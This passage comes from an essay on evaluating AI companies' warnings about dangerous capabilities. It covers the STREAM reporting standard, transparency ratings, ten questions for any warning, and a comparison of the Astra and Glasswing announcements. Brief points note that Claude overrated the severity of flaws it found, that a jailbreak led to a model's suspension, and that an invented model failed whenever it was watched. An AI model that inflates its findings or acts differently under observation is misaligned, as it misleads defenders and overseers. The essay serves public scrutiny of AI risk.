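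Casualties are an indirect measure because they don't show who took shelter, and surveys that asked people directly have produced mixed results. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that a county's actual share of false alarms predicted whether residents took protective action, but not how common they thought false alarms were. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found no link between the actual share and protective action. False alarms probably do some damage, but how much is uncertain.

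Tornado forecasters can calculate their rate of false alarms because they have issued thousands of warnings and soon learn whether a tornado arrived. A prediction that AI will cause a catastrophe within ten years may take ten years to check, and there are too few such predictions to calculate a similar rate. A successful AI warning can also look like a false alarm, because companies that fix their software in response may prevent the attack, whereas taking shelter doesn't stop a tornado.

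Claims about what a model can do are easier to score, because somebody can test the model within weeks. The developer then has to publish the result. Trainor and colleagues point out that the National Weather Service has no system for telling the public that a warning was a false alarm, or why. AI companies could do better, since they issue few warnings and can add a correction to the original page.

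### STREAM, a standard for reporting tests

A warning usually depends on test results, which are hard to judge without details of the test. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, AI companies and other organisations. The standard covers benchmarks for chemical and biological dangers, though they expect it would be fairly easy to extend to hacking.

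STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. They cover the danger a test is meant to measure, how the testers built and scored it, how they tried to bring out the model's full ability, how well the model did, how well people or other comparison points did, and what the developer concluded. Under the last group, which is the most demanding, a developer should say what result would prove its conclusion wrong and whether it decided this before testing. It should also predict how well models will do in the near future, say how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and report any notable disagreements.

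If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer should show it to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include that body's statement in the report. This lets the developer withhold a biological test question, for example, without asking readers to rely entirely on its word. But STREAM measures only the quality of the reporting, so a bad test could score well if the developer described it fully.

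*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria it assessed, 16 were partly met by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which included giving a sample question and saying what would disprove the conclusions. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti had all helped write the standard, and the three reports predate it. They chose companies that were already unusually open, so the industry as a whole was probably doing worse.

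Two of their examples show how an omission can make a model look less dangerous. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests no progress. But OpenAI had used an easy version in which the model picks a single answer. On the harder version that the test's makers recommend, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini beat them on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

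### How open the developers are

Independent ratings suggest which companies disclose enough for outsiders to check. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, graded companies on their safety practices, including transparency. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind received Cs. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute has campaigned for a pause in AI development, so it has an interest in strict grading, though outside experts assigned the grades. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model behaves.

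*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also found low standards, giving 13 companies an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before. New criteria may explain part of the fall, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* acknowledges. The gaps between companies are more informative. The best group scored around 75, the middle around 35 and the worst around 15 (Stanford University, 2025). IBM came first, ahead of companies with much more capable models, so technical ability does not explain the ranking.

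Chinese developers rarely publish safety test results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis studied 857 models that nine companies had released since 2021. Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and nine had one by launch. The companies may have run tests privately, and the count treats minor versions the same as major ones. Still, the lack of a warning about a Chinese model does not show that it is harmless.

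### Ten questions for any warning

The studies, STREAM and the cases of 2026 suggest ten questions that a good warning answers.

1. **What exactly can the model do?** "Hacking" covers everything from spotting a flaw to taking over a company's network. A precise claim tells defenders what to prepare for and gives critics something to disprove.
2. **Who could use it, and against what?** A skill that only a well-funded team can draw out of a model threatens fewer people than one available to any customer. A hospital also needs to know whether the targets include software it runs.
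3. **How did the developer test it, and when did it fail?** Anthropic's 181 successful Firefox attacks sounded more alarming without the footnote explaining that the browser's sandbox was missing. Failures show where existing defences still work.
4. **What can existing tools do?** The added danger is the difference between what attackers can do with the model and what they can already do without it.
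5. **How likely is harm, and by when?** A range costs little trust, and a date lets people check the prediction. If the probability is somebody's personal judgement, the warning should name that person.
6. **What is missing, and why?** A developer can say that it is withholding an attack method until a patch exists. Otherwise readers can't distinguish caution from a lack of evidence.
7. **Who checked?** The answer should include who paid the evaluators, how long they had and whether the company could block their report.
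8. **What does the company stand to gain?** Readers who discover the interest for themselves may wonder what else the company left out.
9. **What happens next?** A warning without a remedy can help attackers more than defenders. The company should explain what it is doing and what other people should do.
10. **What would make the company withdraw the warning?** If no result could count against it, the warning is weak evidence. Naming such a result in advance also makes it harder for the company to let a mistaken warning stand.

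The table applies these questions to two announcements as first published.

| Question | OpenAI on Astra, 7 August 2026 | Anthropic on Glasswing, 7 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact capability | Partly. Quotes a threshold with two alternative conditions but doesn't say which one Astra might meet | Yes. Finding and exploiting software flaws, with three examples |
| Users and targets | Barely. Refers to "attackers" and hardened systems | Yes, broadly. Names hostile states and targets such as banks and power grids |
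| Tests and failures | No. Mentions internal tests and expert assessments, without results | Partly. Gives benchmark scores and links to a technical post that includes failures |
| Existing tools | No. Compares Astra only with the rating of an earlier model | Partly. Compares the model with its predecessor, and with automated tools in one case |
| Probability and date | No. "Cannot rule out" | No. "It will not be long" before such abilities spread |
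| What is missing, and why | No | Yes. Withholds details of unpatched flaws, and publishes hashes for many of them |
| Who checked | Nobody outside yet. Promises tests by government agencies and safety groups | Partly. Partners had used the model for weeks, but no independent evaluator is named |
| Financial interest | No. Calls Astra an upcoming model | Partly. States the later price, $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens |
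| Next steps | Yes for OpenAI's own work, but no advice for the public | Yes. Restricts access, funds repairs and promises a report within 90 days |
| Grounds for withdrawal | No. Describes the finding as preliminary | No |

Anthropic's announcement answers more of the questions, partly because the company had more time. OpenAI published its warning the day after reaching its conclusion, and waiting to fill every gap would have defeated the purpose of an early warning. OpenAI could still have written "we don't know yet" beside the unanswered questions and given a date for answering them.

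A fuller warning is easier to check, but not necessarily more accurate. OpenAI's announcement about Astra was sparse, but the company confirmed 25 days later, on 1 September, that the model met the threshold. Later reviews of the flaws Claude found, by contrast, showed that Claude had overrated their severity. Neither company gave a probability or said what evidence would change its assessment. OpenAI could have added one sentence, for example, promising to lower the rating if Astra failed to break into any of five specified systems within 48 hours.

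A developer can answer all ten questions in a short statement. This one is invented:

> In 40 attempts in May, our unreleased model took over a simulated office network nine times without human help. It failed all 12 times when security staff were watching. Our previous model and two widely used hacking tools never succeeded. A criminal with little training could use the model to attack a small business. Our head of security estimates a 60% to 80% chance that a rival will release a similar model within a year. We are withholding the attack methods until 1 September so that software makers can fix the flaws. We paid an outside laboratory, which repeated the tests over three weeks and was free to publish its findings. We plan to sell this model, but will not release it before the fixes are ready. Businesses should install security updates within two days. If the laboratory's next 40 attempts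 produce fewer than two successes, we will withdraw this warning.

### Believing hype and dismissing a true warning

People who believe hype spend money and attention on a danger that is exaggerated or doesn't exist. Software maintainers are especially vulnerable because many are volunteers, and a flaw wrongly labelled critical takes time away from a real emergency. Governments can overreact too. If Anthropic was right that the jailbreak behind June's suspension of Claude Fable 5 exposed only minor flaws, customers lost the model for more than two weeks for little benefit. If false alarms work as Simmons and Sutter found, one company's exaggeration also makes people less likely to heed the next warning, which may come from a more careful company.

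Dismissing a true warning leaves people exposed, and they may not discover the mistake until somebody attacks them. Anthropic says its roughly 50 initial Glasswing partners found 10,000 flaws. Even if only a tenth of those were really serious, an average partner that had dismissed the April announcement as marketing would have left about 20 serious flaws for attackers to find.

Companies have often misled the public by hiding dangers. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests, the tobacco industry's flawed research and Merck, which obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years. Someone who checks an AI company's statements only for exaggeration could miss a danger the company has hidden.

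People can act on a warning before deciding whether it is true. A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the loss it can be expected to prevent. Suppose a hospital thinks a warning about AI hacking is only 20% likely to be true, and that if it is true, the hospital has a 10% chance of suffering a $10 million attack this year. The chance of an attack is then 2%. Installing updates faster costs $50,000 and would stop half of such attacks, saving an expected $100,000, so the hospital should do it even though it thinks the warning is probably hype. Disconnecting its computers for a month might cost $4 million and save at most an expected $200,000, so the hospital should want much stronger evidence before doing that.

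Cal Newport advises discounting AI companies' claims until someone independent has checked them. That is sound advice for burdensome precautions, but it is too strict for easy ones such as installing updates. The first independent results can take weeks, and a business gains very little by delaying updates until then.

The same arithmetic gives poor guidance on extinction, because the loss is so large that even a tiny probability seems to justify almost any expense. Anyone could demand a sacrifice by describing a big enough disaster, so people need to ask what evidence supports the probability and whether the proposed action would reduce it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers that is most acute where scientific understanding is weakest. It finds robust evidence for some risks, including cybersecurity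 vulnerabilities. A government can therefore act on a well-documented hacking warning now, while asking for better evidence from a company that predicts human extinction.
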